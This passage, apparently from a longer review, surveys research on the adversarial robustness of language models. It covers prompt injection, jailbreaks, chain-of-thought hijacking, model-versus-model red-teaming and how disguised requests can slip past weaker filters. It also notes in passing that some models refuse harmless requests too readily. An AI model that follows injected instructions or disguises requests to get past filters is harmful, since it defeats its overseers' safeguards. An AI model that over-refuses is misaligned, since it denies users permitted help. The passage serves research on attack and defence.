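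Niloy and Rahaman conclude that model size doesn't predict robustness. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about −0.79 to reach significance at the usual level, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The largest model was also less than five times the size of the smallest.

The models' safety ranking depended on the measure. Phi-4, the largest model, was the safest of the seven by a crude judge that looked for refusal phrases and third safest by the main measure. Counting only fully harmful answers made it the second most vulnerable and changed the correlation with size to about +0.3. This measure rests on very few answers, from one for the safest model to 22 for the most vulnerable. Phi-4 was also the main judge, so it graded its own answers.

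Llama 3.1 was the most vulnerable model by the crude judge, with an attack success rate of 40.8%, compared with 18.4% by the main measure. Part of the difference arose because the crude judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals with curly apostrophes were counted as successful attacks. Nobody had checked either judge against reliable human labels.

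### Longer thinking

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, without changing its weights. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which were strong at mathematics for 2024 but still sub-human overall. The researchers did not train either model against the attacks.

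In the main experiments, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by an attacker. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a language model that could revise its text up to 25 times. Longer attacks and more attempts worked better, but for a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.

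The trend was not always smooth. A little more reasoning sometimes made the attack more successful at first, because a model that barely reasoned could fail to work out what the attacker wanted. The 5% of answers with the longest reasoning were also usually hijacked more often than typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop. An attacker can try to cause such loops, or to make the model reason less.

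Extra reasoning did little against an attacker who could freely reword harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. The attacker often removed the harmful intention from a request, and the model then gave general information that its rules arguably allowed. They compare the model to a judge who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time, but can't fix a law full of loopholes. This is a fair explanation for some of the answers they examined, but it makes the claim that extra reasoning improves robustness harder to test, because one can blame any remaining failure on the rules.

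Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. More reasoning made attacks harder but was far from preventing them.

Images were another exception. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered pictures had a 46% success rate at misleading a version of o1 that accepts images, and still had a 39% success rate at the longest reasoning shown.

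### Where later studies disagree

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all sub-human, and varied the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75% with more reasoning. The amount of reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. The prompts for the injection test included an explicit instruction to ignore other instructions in the data, so the model had a clear rule to apply.

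The benefit disappeared when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning and checked it for forbidden content. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to injection then fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, even a small chance of a leak at each token adds up over a long text. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim, because a password has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, but an agent may discuss an injected order there without carrying it out.

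Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, suggest why thinking does so little for refusals. They studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, even when the model appeared to be weighing whether to refuse.

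They also compared answers with reasoning switched on and off, on both harmful and harmless requests. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and type of request. None of the models got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three became more willing to comply in general, and the fourth refused more requests of both kinds.

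Agents seem to handle injected instructions differently. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning made an agent's response harder to predict from its state when it read the injection, so the agent decided whether to follow the injection partly while reasoning. This fits the studies by Zaremba's and Wu's teams, where reasoning helped more against injections than against harmful requests.

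Reasoning doesn't always protect against injections either. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that turning on reasoning made attacks on one model, Qwen-Flash, more successful in nearly every setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that very long reasoning about harmless topics can weaken a model's refusals. Fortune (2025) reports that the attack's success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to at least 80% with extended reasoning. The attacker influences what the model reasons about, so the developer can't assume that the model will use extra reasoning to check the request.

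### The gap between attacker and target

Results also depend on the attacker, although all these experiments treat robustness as a property of the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested language models attacking other language models in over 600 pairings. The 22 attackers had had their refusal training removed, and the 29 targets included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which were leading but sub-human models of early 2025. The attackers tried to persuade the targets to answer 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

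More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues therefore propose that success depends mainly on the gap between the two. They measure capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of academic subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the gap is

g = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the predicted success rate p satisfies

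ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × g + m

For the typical target, k was 1.73 and m was −0.79. When the attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the formula predicts a 31% success rate. If the attacker scores 60% and the target scores 80%, the predicted rate is about 8%. If those scores are swapped, it is 71%.

This could explain why a model seems to become less robust after its release even though it hasn't changed. Its developer tested it against the attackers of the time, and better ones appeared later. Progress also helps both attackers and defenders, as FAR.AI had warned, because a new model that resists older attackers better can also be better at attacking other models.

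Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than people. Their forecast covers only attacks by persuasion, and they assume that people attack as well as a model with a human-level MMLU-Pro score would. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted attacking ability better than scores in science and technology did, which suggests that persuading a model takes some of the same skills as persuading a person.

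Specialised attackers may not follow the formula. The program that beat KataGo was a poor Go player, and GCG has no general ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could miss a weak model trained specifically to attack.

Four early Llama targets didn't follow the trend either. They were much more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refused too readily in general, and that the smaller Llama 3 model had been trained on attacks. Later Llama models, though more capable, returned to the trend. This is good evidence that safety training can make a weak model robust, and that a developer's next generation of models can lose this advantage.

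### Theoretical reasons on both sides

One reason for pessimism is that robustness may conflict with accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019. In their toy setting, a classifier guesses a label y, which is either +1 or −1, from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability 0.95. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

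A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all of them shrinks the noise to 0.01, and the sign of the average then gives the right label 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, each 0.03y becomes −0.03y, and a classifier that uses the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected, because a shift of 0.06 can't change the sign of 1, but it is right at most 95% of the time.

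No cleverer classifier escapes this. If the strong feature is right with probability r, any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − d on unaltered inputs has accuracy under attack of at most

d × r / (1 − r)

With r = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The result assumes that the classifier has no reliable feature beyond the one that is right 95% of the time, and that the attacker can easily reverse all the others. Neither assumption has to hold for language. People can tell from a passage whether a character died, even when someone has tried to obscure it, so a text often contains evidence that is both reliable and hard to fake. Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. The drawbacks of real defences, such as refusing harmless requests, may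 therefore come from imperfect methods rather than from an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Arguments that no filter can be fully reliable start from the fact that developers want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. An attacker can then, in principle, disguise a request so that decoding it takes more computation than the filter can do but less than the model can. The filter can't distinguish this request from a harmless one in the same disguise, so it must block both or let both through. The same problem arises with answers if an attacker can get the model to disguise those too.

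Several defences are possible even if this argument is right. A developer can block everything the filter can't read, which causes little disruption if ordinary users rarely send such text. The developer can also make the filter as capable as the model, or have it monitor the model's internal activity after the model has decoded the request. Even if a disguised request gets past the filter, the model may still refuse it. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises such as encodings almost never worked on Fable 5.

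The main theoretical reason for optimism is that better understanding should reduce errors of every kind. If a model represents what a text means, instead of relying on the words that usually accompany that meaning, an attacker has fewer superficial features to manipulate. In the toy setting, better understanding corresponds to a more reliable strong feature. If that feature were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could be almost perfectly accurate and robust at the same time.

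McDonald and colleagues found some evidence for this in experiments with images. They tested three versions of LLaVA, a sub-human model that accepts images. One version had little or no adversarial training, one had a moderate amount and one had a lot. They told each version to ignore any writing in an image, while an attacker altered the pixels to try to make it repeat that writing. The instruction made the most robust version much harder to attack but did not help the least robust one. They explain that a model can follow instructions about an altered input only if it still represents that input well enough.

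Successful attacks also looked different: meaningless noise could make the least robust version call a football a cube, but to fool the most robust version, the attacker had to make the ball look like a cube, which might mislead a person too. The better representations came from adversarial training, though, and differences in size did not explain the results. The optimistic argument may therefore be right that better representations make models more robust, but wrong that ordinary progress produces them.

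### Size, safety spending and filters

A new flagship model is usually larger than its predecessor, has had more safety training and runs behind newer filters. If it resists attacks better, any of these could be the reason.

The Pythia models give the clearest evidence on size because they differ in little else, and among them size had a weak and unreliable effect on robustness. Adversarial training had a large effect on models of a fixed size. Larger models also learned more from each attack, so a developer who puts the same safety effort into a larger model may get a more robust one.

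One can measure the effect of filters by testing the same model with and without them. VentureBeat reports such a test from Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.8, a model much closer to human level than those in the experiments on size. Single injection attempts in a programming environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without added safeguards and 2.09% with them, so the safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

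An outsider who measured only the 2.09% failure rate could not tell whether the model would fail just as rarely without its added safeguards. This matters to anyone who runs the model without them.
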